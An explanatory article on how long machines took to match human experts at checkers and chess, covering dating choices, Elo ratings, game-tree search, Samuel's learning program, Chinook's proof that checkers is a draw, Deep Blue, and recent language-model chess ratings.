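# How long machines took to match human experts, skill by skill

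## What does it mean to say that a machine took forty years to learn a skill?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computer science that builds machines to do things that require thought or skill from people. Since the early 1950s, AI researchers have mostly worked on human skills one at a time, including checkers, chess, Go, speech recognition, translation, driving and reading the time from a clock face. Machines now match or beat people who are good at many of these skills. Reaching that point took from a few years to several decades.

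Checkers is one of the long cases, at about forty years. Christopher Strachey's program, the first for the game, ran in 1951. In 1994, 43 years later, a program called Chinook became Man-Machine World Champion in a match against Marion Tinsley, the best player of his time. The dates come from *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, which drew mostly on Wikipedia and calls its data "somewhat unreliable".

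Forty years is the difference between a start date and an end date. Both dates are choices, and another defensible pair can give a figure of eight years instead.

### Choosing the two dates

The interval for a skill is the number of years from the first serious attempt to the first human-level performance by a machine. The first serious attempt is the first working program or published research project that aimed to perform the skill itself. Human-level performance means matching a stated group of people on a stated test. The group may be beginners, typical adults, professionals or the best person alive. A machine that does better than the best person on the same test is superhuman.

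The count for chess could start at several dates. In 1914 the Spanish engineer Torres y Quevedo built a device that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a lone king, but it could play nothing else. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950) described how a computer might play the whole game, but his design was only on paper. According to the survey *Computer Chess and Search*, the first chess model of the 1950s was a hand simulation, in which a person does the computer's steps. Programs for parts of the game followed, and the first full working program appeared in print in 1958. Counting from Shannon's design therefore adds about eight years compared with counting from the first published, working program.

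The end date is just as poorly defined. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, but winning one match does not prove it was the stronger player overall. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) instead uses 2006, when the highest machine rating passed the highest human one.

An invented case makes the arithmetic easier to see. Suppose that a board game called Harrow has this history:

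| Year | Event | Years since the first program |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | An engineer publishes a design on paper | – |
| 1965 | A program plays a complete game | 0 |
| 1973 | A program holds its own against beginners | 8 |
| 1980 | A laboratory funds a full-time team | 15 |
| 1990 | A program draws level with professionals | 25 |
| 2005 | A program draws level with the world champion | 40 |

Harrow took 8, 25 or 40 years, depending on which group of people it is compared with. The answer also depends on the starting point. Matching the champion took 45 years counting from the paper design, or 25 counting from the funded team. That 25-year period is different from the 25 years it took to match the professionals, though a headline writer could easily confuse the two.

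Splitting the history into three stages avoids some of this. The first stage runs from the first attempt to beginner level (8 years for Harrow), the second from beginner to the best human (32 years), and the third covers any progress beyond that. Progress can be slow in one stage and quick in another. For chess, AI Impacts puts the first stage at about zero years and the climb from beginner to superhuman at about 49. For Go, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) gives up to 19 years before beginner level and more than 30 after it. The third stage usually has no natural end. Checkers is a partial exception because researchers solved the game in 2007, proving by computation that perfect play leads to a draw.

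### Scoring people and machines on the same test

The oldest test is a match, which is easy to understand but produces few results and can be decided by accident. Chinook and Tinsley drew all six games they played in 1994. Tinsley then withdrew with pancreatic cancer, and the title went to the program.

Ratings draw on many more games. The usual system bears the name of Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master. One way to reach his formula is to give each player a strength, a positive number s, and to suppose that A beats B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). A player three times as strong as the opponent then wins three games in four. A rating is the same strength on a logarithmic scale, R = 400 log10(s), so a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength. Putting the ratings back into the probability gives

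E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

where E_A is A's expected score per game, with a win worth 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0.

When a player rated 1800 faces one rated 1600, the exponent is (1600 − 1800)/400 = −0.5. Since 10^−0.5 is about 0.316, the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76. A table in the regulations of FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, gives the same figure for any lead from 198 to 206 points. The score is a share of the points, including those from draws, so 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses in a hundred games would give 0.76.

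Ratings then change with results. The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* gives the new rating as the old one plus K × (actual score − expected score), where K caps the change. With K at 20, the 1800 player gains about 5 points for beating the 1600 player and loses about 15 for losing to them.

The rating scale has no fixed zero. FIDE itself calls the scale arbitrary, and a rating has meaning only among players who have met each other or share opponents. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) rated AI models on games against one another, including chess and checkers, and set the weakest model to 0, so a 900 on that list can't be compared with a human player's 900. The 2006 date for chess also depends on a comparison between lists. AI Impacts compared a program called Rybka, rated 2902 on a Swedish list of chess computers, with Kasparov's 2851 from human tournaments,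 and the comparison is valid only as far as the two lists share a scale.

Most skills don't involve an opponent, so researchers use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. If a program mislabels 80 photographs out of 1,000, its error rate is 8%. To judge whether that is good, researchers have to give the same photographs to people. Their score is the human baseline, and it depends heavily on who they are. AI Impacts (2020) reports that programs took three years to get from the level of untrained people to that of trained people at image classification, so the choice of people alone can shift the end date by three years. Unlike Elo ratings, a benchmark also has a maximum score. Once the top systems score close to the maximum, the benchmark is saturated and can no longer separate one from another.

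### How a game program chooses a move

A perfect chess program is simple to describe, but Shannon's calculations show why nobody can build one. It would follow every sequence of legal moves to a win, a loss or a draw, and then work backwards to choose its move. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly a thousand possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10^120. A machine that checked one sequence every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its opening move.

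Practical programs use game-tree search to work out moves and replies to a limited depth, then score the resulting positions with an evaluation function. Shannon's version counted a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, took off half a point for each weak pawn, and added a tenth of a point for each legal move. It then subtracted the same total for the other side. If White has an extra rook and Black an extra knight and pawn, White leads by 5 − 3 − 1 = 1 point. If White also has 35 legal moves to Black's 25, the lead grows to 2. Shannon offered the formula as an illustration and described two of its weights as rough estimates.

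The program still has to use the scores to choose a move, which is difficult because the opponent chooses too. Shannon's small example has three possible moves with three replies to each. The table below keeps his results for the three moves, with invented scores for the nine final positions. High scores favour the program.

| Program's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Score after the best reply |
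|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +9 | +3 | −7 |
| C | +2 | −6 | +5 | −6 |

Move B could lead to the highest-scoring position, the +9, but a competent opponent will pick the −7 instead. So the program takes the minimum of each row, then the maximum of those minima, and plays A for a score of +1. This method, called minimax, extends to deeper searches by alternating between maximum and minimum from the final positions back to the current one.

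Much of that work is unnecessary. Once the program has found that A guarantees +1, it turns to B, where the first reply scores −7. The opponent can therefore hold B to −7 or worse, so A is better and the program can skip the other two replies. The first reply to C scores +2, which is better than A's +1, so the program checks the second, which scores −6, and skips the third. It reaches the same decision after scoring six positions instead of nine. This shortcut is called alpha-beta pruning, after two running values, the score that the program can already guarantee itself and the score to which the opponent can already hold it. Several people developed the idea independently in the 1950s and early 1960s, and Hart and Edwards (1961) explained the reasoning in an MIT memo, *The Tree Prune (TP) Algorithm*.

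On a tree this small, pruning saves little work, but the saving grows quickly with depth. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Alpha Beta* considers a game with 40 moves in every position. Looking two moves ahead, one by each side, takes 1,600 evaluations without pruning and as few as 79 with it. Looking eight moves ahead takes about 6.6 trillion without pruning and as few as about 5.1 million with it. In the best case, pruning lets a program search about twice as deep for the same work, but only if it tries the strongest moves first, and there is no way to be sure of these in advance.

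Pruning does not fix errors in evaluation. Shannon pointed out that one side is briefly a queen ahead halfway through an exchange of queens, so a piece count at that moment is misleading. He proposed following such lines until the captures were over. A program can therefore improve by searching deeper, which depends largely on computing speed, or by judging positions better, which for decades meant people writing chess knowledge into the formula by hand.

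### Learning from examples and from self-play

A neural network is a way to get a formula without writing it by hand. It takes in numbers that represent, for example, the pieces on a board's 64 squares or the brightness of each dot in a photograph, and passes them through layers of simple arithmetic that use adjustable weights. Its output is also numerical, such as a score for the position or a probability that the photograph contains a dog.

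The network's weights usually start at random, so its first answers are useless. The training program then works through small batches of examples with known answers. For each batch, it measures the network's error and calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would reduce that error. It then adjusts all the weights a little in the direction that helps. After enough rounds, the network usually does well on similar examples that were not in the training set.

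The examples can come from records of human play. In a review of chess programs, *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) describes Maia, a program trained to predict the move a person of a given level would make. This makes Maia a human-like opponent, as its makers intended. Such training does not directly reward a network for playing better than the people it copies.

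Self-play gets around that limit by training a program on games against copies of itself. The best-known case is AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017. Its network proposes moves and scores positions. A tree search uses those proposals to look further ahead, so it generally judges a position better than the network alone. Training adjusts the network to match the search's choices and to predict who won. The improved network then guides the next round of games, and the cycle repeats. Bhaskar and colleagues recount that AlphaZero surpassed the strongest programs with handwritten evaluation functions, and that Stockfish, a leading program of the older type, later switched to a neural network to evaluate positions.

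Self-play needs exact rules and an automatic way to tell who won, as in chess. Face recognition lacks these, since someone must first say whose face is in the picture.

### One skill, two intervals

Deep Blue, Chinook and AlphaZero are specialised systems, built or trained for one skill or a few related ones. A general-purpose model learns from broad data and takes on many different tasks. *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, lists writing, coding, translating and generating images. Most such models today are large language models, neural networks that learn to continue text. The two kinds can reach human level at the same skill decades apart, so any claim about how long machines took to match human experts has to specify which kind it covers.

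Specialised chess programs passed the best human players long ago, but language models still trail human experts. *LLM CHESS* (2025) tested language models and estimated their ratings on the scale of the website chess.com, where the average user has 611 and the former world champion Magnus Carlsen has 2839. Only OpenAI's o3 was rated above the average user. By October 2026, Bhaskar and colleagues estimated ratings of 2071 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and 2201 for Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro on the scale of another site, Lichess, where the median grandmaster has 2730. The two sites' ratings are not interchangeable, so the difference between the studies does not measure a year's progress. Under Elo's formula, the Lichess ratings imply that Gemini would be expected to score about 4.5 points in a hundred games against the median grandmaster.

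Bhaskar and colleagues also built their own model, QUEEN, which reached 2697. It contains a small language model, but they joined that to a network already trained on chess and trained the combination only on chess, so it belongs with the specialised systems.

The earliest attempt they cite to adapt a general-purpose language model to chess dates from 2020. Counting from then, such models took at most about five years to pass the average chess.com user, though an earlier model outside the *LLM CHESS* tests may have done it sooner. None of the models that Bhaskar and colleagues tested has matched the median grandmaster, so we can give only a minimum time for that, which is six years so far. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and leaving it out of an average makes machines look faster than they have been.

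## Why did checkers take about forty years?

Computer checkers (draughts in Britain) has a complete history, from the first program to a proof of how perfect play ends. Each player starts with twelve men on the dark squares of a chessboard. Men move one square diagonally forward and capture by jumping, and a player who can capture must do so. A man that reaches the far side becomes a king, which can also move backward. A player with no legal move loses.

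Christopher Strachey, a British schoolteacher, wrote the first checkers program in his spare time. According to Guinness World Records' *First videogame*, he chose checkers because it was harder than noughts and crosses but simpler than chess. History of Information's *"Game of Draughts," One of the Earliest Computer Games* dates the first run to 30 July 1951, on a computer at the National Physical Laboratory near London, where the program used up all the memory. Strachey then moved it to a larger machine in Manchester. Link's *Programming ENTER*, which describes rerunning the Manchester version on an emulator, dates that version to 1951, while *First videogame* puts the first game in July 1952. The start date is uncertain by about a year.

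### How Samuel's program learned

Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, took up checkers in the 1950s to study how machines could learn. Samuel (1959) explained in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that he preferred it to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate on learning. His basic program was much like Strachey's, but it ran on a larger and faster machine. It looked at least three moves ahead, counting each player's turn as one move, and went further when captures were pending. It then scored the final positions with a formula like Shannon's, a weighted sum of board features. The main feature was the piece count, in which two kings were worth three men. Others measured positional advantages such as mobility, the number of squares a player could move to.

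Samuel's first learning method was rote learning. The program stored each position that came up in play, along with the score from its search. A stored score might come from a search three moves ahead. When a later three-move search ended at the same position, the program used that score instead of its scoring formula, so the result was as good as that of a six-move search. The program stored this result too, and a later game could extend it to nine moves.

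At first the program could not use its stored scores to finish a game. Two kings nearly always beat one, so every move in such an ending led to the same winning score, including moves that wasted time. Samuel fixed this by subtracting a little from a score for each move it was passed back through. If a win scores 100 and each move subtracts 1, a win in five moves scores 95 and a win in nine scores 91, so the program chooses the five-move win.

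Rote learning helped only when the program reached a stored position again. Samuel's second method, generalisation learning, changed the weights in the formula, which could improve the scoring of positions the program had never met. The program scored the current position directly with the formula, then searched ahead and scored it again from the positions it found. The second score was usually more reliable, because the search had played out some of the captures. The program then tried to reduce the difference between the two scores.

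Suppose the piece count is level, and the formula gives mobility a weight of 2 and control of the centre a weight of 1. The program leads by 3 in mobility and trails by 1 in the centre, so the direct score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The search returns 9, so the error is +4. A simple rule changes each weight by the error times the feature's value times a small constant, here 0.05.

| Feature | Value | Old weight | Change | New weight |
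|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | +3 | 2 | 0.05 × 4 × 3 = +0.6 | 2.6 |
| Centre | −1 | 1 | 0.05 × 4 × (−1) = −0.2 | 0.8 |

With the new weights, the direct score is 2.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 1 = 7, which is closer to 9. Samuel used a rougher rule, which recorded how often each feature's sign matched the error's sign over many moves and set the weights from those records. The program could practise against a copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed. Samuel also had to specify that having more pieces was good. He wrote that with the sign of that term reversed, the program would only get better at giving its pieces away.

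After eight to ten hours of machine time, the program could play better than Samuel himself, who admitted that he was not a very good player. Progress soon levelled off. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel (1967) blamed the list of features. The program could adjust the features' weights but could not invent new features, so people had to supply them. Samuel had consulted some of the best players in the world and found them "quite unable to express their immense knowledge of the game in words".

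By then Samuel was using 27 features and had replaced the simple sum with signature tables, as he called them, which scored each combination of values within a small group of features. Unlike a sum of separate terms, a table can record that two features matter only when they occur together. Samuel thought the new method was much better, but the program still could not outplay masters. In an unfinished epilogue, *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1980), he wrote that his hopes for the tables "were never realized". Even players below master strength had found weaknesses in the program and steered games towards them. He had no immediate remedy and had other work to do, so he stopped.

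### The game against Robert Nealey

Meanwhile, the program had become famous for a single win. In 1961 the editors of a book on AI asked Samuel for a paper with an appendix on the program's best game, and he decided to find the program a strong opponent. He chose Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut, and in 1962 the program beat him. IBM's *Research News* called Nealey a former state champion and "one of the nation's foremost players".

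The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reprints an account of the game by Jonathan Schaeffer, the computer scientist who later led the Chinook project. Nealey was not a former champion when he played the program. He won the Connecticut title four years later, and no recognised master had ever won it. He called himself a master, but other players seem to have ranked him one class lower. Schaeffer checked the moves with Chinook and found that the game was level until Nealey's sixteenth move, which gave up the last man guarding his back row and let the program make a king. Nine moves later the program made a serious mistake, but Nealey missed the chance to draw.

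The program did worse after that. Nealey won a six-game rematch by post with one win and five draws. Schaeffer writes that in 1966 the program played four games each against Walter Hellman and Derek Oldbury, who were contesting the world championship, and lost all eight. Samuel's 1967 paper instead describes a 1965 match against Hellman, in which the program lost four games by post and drew one hurried game in person.

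Samuel never claimed to have solved checkers, but others said he had. In 1979 the magazine *Omni* claimed that computers had been unbeatable at the game for several years. Most games researchers had moved to chess. Duke University had a checkers program in the 1970s, but few other people tried to build one of championship strength. The belief that checkers was solved still affected funding in the 1990s, when Canada's main science funding agency refused to support Schaeffer's AI research on the game. When he asked a member of the agency why, the man began by asking whether Samuel hadn't solved it thirty years earlier.

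### What Chinook added

Schaeffer's group at the University of Alberta began work on Chinook in 1989. *A World Championship Caliber Checkers Program* (Schaeffer, Culberson and colleagues, 1992) reports that by 1990 Chinook had finished second to Marion Tinsley in the US National Open, which qualified it to challenge him for the world title. A dedicated team with the computers of 1989 therefore needed about a year to reach a level that Samuel's program never approached.

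Chinook used the alpha-beta search method. Its minimum search depth averaged 19 moves in 1992 and was at least two moves greater in 1994. It searched promising lines further and cut weak ones short. The team found that one tactic, giving up a man to capture two, caused about half of the worst scoring errors. They worked out about eight million cases in advance and stored each as a yes or a no, so Chinook could look up the answer.

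Chinook's evaluation function had about two dozen main components, close to the number of features in Samuel's. The team set the weights by hand, which worked better than the automatic methods they tried, including neural networks. Samuel's central idea, that the program should learn its own weights, therefore contributed little to the program that finally won the title.

Chinook's main weakness in 1992 was its opening book, a store of prepared first moves. For the 1994 match, the team adopted a much larger book by Martin Bryant, the author of a rival program. Chinook spent months checking it and corrected several hundred positions. The team also looked for sound but unfamiliar moves, because Tinsley remembered the published ones.

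The endgame databases gave Chinook the exact result of every position with only a few pieces left, which no human player had. The team built them backwards. If one piece is left, its owner has won. Any position with two pieces leads either to a one-piece position, whose result is known, or to a repetition, which is a draw. Once the program has worked out every two-piece position, it can do the same for three pieces, and so on. By 1992 the databases held about 40 billion positions, including all those with up to seven pieces and a few with eight. In 1994 they held 148 billion. Because captures are compulsory, pieces leave the board quickly, and in most games Chinook could determine the final result within the first ten moves.

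The false belief that checkers was finished probably delayed progress by years, but slow computers also held the field back. According to the figures in Samuel's 1967 paper, his program could score 66,000 positions in about five minutes, or about 220 a second. The databases of 1992 filled two gigabytes after compression, far more than the memory of any machine Samuel had used. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) report in *Checkers Is Solved* that computing the eight-piece databases took seven years, from 1989 to 1996, and that the same job took a month in 2001. A well-funded team in the 1970s could have built a much stronger program than Samuel's, but without most of the benefit that Chinook got from its databases.

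### The matches with Tinsley and Lafferty

Tinsley lost only seven games from 1950 until his death in 1995, according to *Marion Tinsley* (Schaeffer, 1996). During an exhibition match in 1990, he told Schaeffer that Chinook would regret the move it had just made. Chinook, searching about twenty moves ahead, rated its position as better. It lost, and Schaeffer estimates that it would have needed to search sixty moves ahead to find out why.

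The American and English checkers federations refused to let a computer play for the human title. Tinsley resigned as champion and agreed to play Chinook anyway, and the federations hastily created a separate man-machine championship. The table gives Chinook's results in these matches and in two preparatory matches in 1994.

| Match | Opponent | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 1990, exhibition | Tinsley | 0 | 1 | 13 |
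| August 1992, title match | Tinsley | 2 | 4 | 33 |
| April 1994, test match | Oldbury | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| July 1994, test match | Don Lafferty | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| August 1994, title match | Tinsley | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| August 1994, title match | Lafferty | 1 | 1 | 18 |
| January 1995, title match | Lafferty | 1 | 0 | 31 |

Three of Chinook's four losses in 1992 came from opening mistakes, and the fourth was a forfeit from a drawn position. *A Re-examination of Brute-Force Search* (Schaeffer, Lu and colleagues, 1993) concluded that existing search methods would not be enough to defeat human champions at games as complex as checkers. Chinook's team spent the next two years improving the program for the rematch.

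The 1994 match in Boston was scheduled for twenty games. Tinsley came close to losing the second and resigned the match after the sixth, a few days before doctors diagnosed his cancer. The organisers flew in Lafferty, whom Schaeffer's team considered the second-best human player, and Chinook drew the match against him to keep the title. Schaeffer (2019) called the victory "bittersweet".

Six draws are weak evidence of who was stronger, and Tinsley may still have been the better player in 1994. Chinook and Tinsley had also drawn four games at the US championship shortly before, which makes ten draws in ten games that year. But they had drawn 33 of their 39 games in 1992, when Tinsley was clearly ahead. If each game had the same chance of a draw as in 1992, about 85%, ten straight draws would still happen about one time in five.

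The evidence that Chinook was better than everyone except Tinsley is stronger. In April 1994 it beat Oldbury, who held the official human title, though the score stayed secret until after the Tinsley match. In 1994 and 1995 Chinook lost one of 152 games against masters and grandmasters. The American federation then rated it 2712, 80 points above the best human. A player with that lead is expected to score about 60% of the points. According to the University of Alberta, Chinook was clearly much stronger than any human by 1996, and the team retired it. Tinsley had died by then, so nobody could test that claim against the most important opponent.

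### How the proof worked

Tinsley's withdrawal gave Schaeffer's group a reason to try to build a program that played perfectly. If checkers was a draw with perfect play, such a program could never lose to Tinsley or anyone else. But the game has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, far too many to examine one by one.

The group worked from both ends of the game. The databases eventually covered every position with ten pieces or fewer, about 39 trillion in all. Other programs searched forward from the opening position. One kept track of the proof and picked the positions whose results the proof still required, and the others searched those positions until they could establish a result, usually by reaching the databases. The group estimated that the forward search covered roughly 10^14 positions, or about one in every five million possible positions. The databases held about one in thirteen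 million.

So small a share was enough because a proof needs only one good move at each turn for the side it is defending, though it must cover every move by the other side. Black, who moves first, has seven opening moves. For one of them, the group checked all seven of White's replies and found that Black could at least draw against each, and that one reply held Black to a draw. The group also had to show that none of Black's other six moves could win, which took only one good reply by White to each. For five of the six, the search could start right after that reply. For the sixth, it had to cover seven continuations by Black. The proof therefore needed 7 + 5 + 7 = 19 openings instead of the roughly 300 possible three-move sequences.

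Schaeffer told Scientific American, in *Computers Solve Checkers*, that the last branches of the proof were solved on 27 April 2007. The proof showed that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly. The group checked its results for consistency, and other researchers independently verified parts of the calculation. The proof gives a strategy that never loses from the starting position, so no later player or program can do better there against perfect play. It does not always show how to exploit an opponent's mistake, and AI Impacts notes that programs could still get better at beating weaker players. It also doesn't establish whether the 1994 version of Chinook would have beaten Tinsley, since that program did not play perfectly.

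### Three possible end dates

In *Solving the Game of Checkers*, Schaeffer and Lake (1996) distinguished between solving the game publicly, practically and provably. The count of years could end at any of three dates, one for each sense.

| End date | Event | Standard | Years from 1951 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | Samuel's program beats Nealey | One game against a good local player | 11 |
| 1994 | Chinook takes the title from Tinsley | The best human player, by resignation | 43 |
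| 2007 | Schaeffer's group completes the proof | Perfect play | 56 |

The 1962 date is too early for expert play, because the program lost its rematch and never beat a leading player. Readers who doubt that Chinook had matched Tinsley by 1994 can use 1996, when it was much stronger than any living player, but this adds only two years.

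## Why did chess take almost fifty years?

Chess took 49 years by two different counts. The first runs from 1948, when Alan Turing and the economist David Champernowne began designing a chess program on paper, to 1997, when Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. The second, by AI Impacts, runs from the first complete program in 1957 to 2006, when a machine's rating first exceeded the best human rating. Counting from the 1957 program to the Kasparov match gives only 40 years. On any count, slow computers caused most of the delay, though researchers also spent years on a kind of program that turned out to be weaker.

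No computer of the time could run Turing and Champernowne's program, so Turing worked out its moves by hand, and it lost to a colleague in 1952. Stezano recounts on the History website that Kasparov played the program, by then known as Turochamp, in June 2012 and beat it in 16 moves.

### Searching everything or searching selectively

Shannon described two ways to build a chess program. Type A examines every legal move and every reply to a fixed depth, then scores the positions it reaches. Type B examines only promising moves, but follows checks, captures and other forcing moves until the position settles. Neither could search to the end of the game, because he estimated that there were 10^120 possible sequences of moves. A dictionary listing the right move for every position was also impractical, because he estimated that there were roughly 10^43 positions.

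Shannon expected Type A to be slow and weak. Looking three moves ahead for each side meant scoring about a billion positions. Even at a millionth of a second per position, a speed he called very optimistic, choosing a move would take more than 16 minutes. Strong players examine far fewer positions. Shannon cited an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot in which a master chose a move after considering 44.

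A Type B program needs two extra formulas. One tests whether a position is quiet enough to score. A position in which a pawn is attacking a rook, for example, is not quiet enough. The other formula rates how worthwhile each move is to explore, with high ratings for checks and captures. The required rating rises with depth, so the program explores fewer moves from each position as it looks further ahead. Shannon warned that this formula must not discard moves that put a piece where the opponent can take it, because they look bad at first sight but are often very strong.

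Early programmers tried both types. In 1956 a group at the Los Alamos laboratory ran a Type A program on a 6 × 6 board without bishops. It looked two moves ahead for each side and beat someone who had just learned the rules. Alex Bernstein of IBM chose Type B for his 1957 program, which played on the full board. It looked equally far ahead but considered only seven plausible moves in each position, so it had to score 7^4 = 2,401 final positions instead of about 810,000. Mac Hack, a Type B program written by Richard Greenblatt and colleagues at MIT, became the first program to play in human tournaments in 1967.

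The ratings below come from different lists and are approximate. The rating for Bernstein's program is especially doubtful because AI Impacts found no transparent source for it.

| Year | Program | Search | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Los Alamos | Every move, reduced board | Beat a beginner |
| 1957 | Bernstein's program | Seven moves per position | About 800 |
| 1967 | Mac Hack | Selective | About 1400, an amateur |
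| 1978 | Chess 4.7 | Every move | About 2000, a strong amateur |
| 1983 | Belle | Every move | About 2250, a master |
| 1988 | Deep Thought | Every move, some lines deeper | About 2550, a grandmaster |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | Every move, some lines deeper | Beat the world champion |

### Why selective search lost

The weak point of a Type B program was the formula that discarded moves. If the formula kept the best move 98% of the time, it would do so on every turn in only about 45% of 40-move games (0.98^40), and against a good opponent one omission can be enough to lose. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in *AI as Sport* (1997), a review of a book on computer chess, that early programs sometimes discarded good moves and that examining every move made them play better. He added that this was feasible because a chess position offers only about 40 moves.

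Shannon's objection to Type A was also much weaker by then, because his estimate did not include alpha-beta pruning. For a search of three moves by each side, with 30 legal moves in every position, pruning can cut the work from 729 million evaluations to 30^3 + 30^3 − 1 = 53,999, which takes about a twentieth of a second at Shannon's speed. Real programs save less. At Bernstein's depth, a search of every move takes 1,799 evaluations in the best case, fewer than his program needed to search seven moves per position without pruning. Selective programs could prune as well, and Mac Hack did, but full-width programs (those that examine every move) could now find short tactics without the risk of discarding one.

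Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, adds some practical reasons. Minimax was easy to program and tolerated programming errors. In 1976 Peter Jennings fitted a chess program into 1,024 bytes of memory. A faster computer also made a full-width program stronger without new ideas, so its programmers could show progress every year.

The change came with programs David Slate and Larry Atkin wrote at Northwestern University. McCarthy dated the change to about 1969, but Slate and Atkin's first full-width program, Chess 4.0, did not compete until 1973. Ensmenger writes that researchers almost completely abandoned Type B after Chess 4.0's success.

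Selection later returned in a safer form, with modern programs usually searching poor-looking moves less deeply at first and looking deeper if the result is surprising. The Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* describes most of today's programs as closer to Type A, with some features of Type B. Shannon was therefore right that selection was valuable, but the programs of the 1960s weren't good enough at it.

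### What an extra level of search was worth

Ken Thompson of Bell Labs measured how much a program gained from searching deeper. His chess machine, Belle, had special circuits for generating and scoring moves and examined about 160,000 positions a second. Thompson set versions of Belle against each other, varying only the search depth. Depth is measured in plies, and one ply is one move by one side.

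The four-ply version beat the three-ply version by 16 points to 4. In Elo's formula, a score of 80% corresponds to a lead of 400 log10(0.8/0.2), or about 241 Elo points. Thompson ran five such matches between versions searching three to eight plies, and *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) gives the average gain as 246 points per ply. A second experiment, at four to nine plies, gave 217.

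Thompson's calculations assumed that each additional ply took about 5.5 times as much computing as the one before. That is about 2.46 doublings (2^2.46 ≈ 5.5), so a gain of 246 rating points per ply amounts to 100 points for each doubling of speed. The second experiment gives about 88 points per doubling.

These figures are imprecise because each match had only 20 games. The five-ply version scored 14.5 points against the four-ply version, which implies a lead of 168 rating points. Heinz's formula for the standard error of a scoring rate w over n games is √(w(1 − w)/n), which here is √(0.725 × 0.275/20), or about 0.10. The 95% range for the score is 53% to 92%, so the lead could be anywhere from 20 to more than 420 rating points. Heinz judged that none of the published experiments of this kind had enough games to measure the gain reliably. In his own experiment, he ran 17,150 games between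 versions of Fritz 6, a commercial program, at depths of 5 to 12 plies. As the depth increased, the deeper version won less often and drew more often, so each extra ply helped less.

Thompson still made a good forecast from his results. He later recalled estimating in the early 1980s that a program would be world class at 12 or 13 plies. Belle searched about eight. Searching four plies deeper would take about 915 (5.5^4) times as much computing. Belle would have needed to search roughly 150 million positions a second to do that in the same time. Deep Blue averaged about 200 million a second when it beat Kasparov.

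However, the estimate of 100 rating points per doubling of speed was too high. Deep Blue was about 1,250 times as fast as Belle, or 10.3 doublings. At 100 points per doubling, its rating would have been near 3280, almost 500 points above Kasparov's. At 50 points, it would have been about 2765, which fits the match much better. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) reports that the accepted value had fallen from 50 points ten years earlier to about 30. Matches between near-copies of one program may exaggerate small differences, and Heinz's results suggest that the gains also shrink as programs search deeper.

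At the lower figure of 50 points per doubling, a program rated 2000 that relied on speed alone would need about 16 doublings to reach 2800, or roughly 65,000 times as much computing. At one doubling every two years, that would take 32 years. Custom chips, parallel machines and better evaluation shortened the actual wait. Chess 4.7 was rated near 2000 in 1978, 19 years before Deep Blue's win.

### Deep Blue against Kasparov

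Deep Blue grew out of ChipTest, a machine that Feng-hsiung Hsu and fellow students at Carnegie Mellon University built in the mid-1980s. ChipTest examined about 50,000 positions a second. Its successor, Deep Thought, examined about 700,000, close to the speed that Shannon had called very optimistic. In 1988 Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen, and IBM then hired members of the team.

The 1997 version of Deep Blue was a 30-node supercomputer with 16 chess chips on each node. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) gives the speed of each chip as 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. The 480 chips could in theory have examined about a billion positions a second, but the machine averaged only a fifth of that, largely because one alpha-beta search is hard to divide among many processors. A chip may work through a line that a result from another chip would have ruled out.

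Search speed only partly explains Deep Blue's strength, and Hsu called it secondary. The Deep Blue team tried to build every evaluation term from the chess books into the chip, along with terms for the known weaknesses of computers. They also left room to connect extra circuits in case new weaknesses appeared. The finished chip recognised about 8,000 features of a position, compared with ten in Shannon's illustrative formula. The team tuned the features' weights with grandmasters' help.

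Kasparov played the team's machines three times. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) describes the 1989 match as an easy win for him at a fast time limit.

| Match | Machine | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1989, New York | Deep Thought | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| February 1996, Philadelphia | Deep Blue | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| May 1997, New York | Deep Blue | 2 | 1 | 3 |

In 1996 Deep Blue won the first game of its match against Kasparov, the first time a computer had beaten a reigning world champion at normal tournament speed. Kasparov then found positions that it handled badly and won the match 4–2. For the rematch in 1997, the team roughly doubled the number of chips and improved how the machine evaluated positions. Kasparov won the first game but resigned the second in a position that analysts soon thought he might have drawn. After three draws, he went wrong in the opening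 of the last game and lost in 19 moves, which gave Deep Blue the match.

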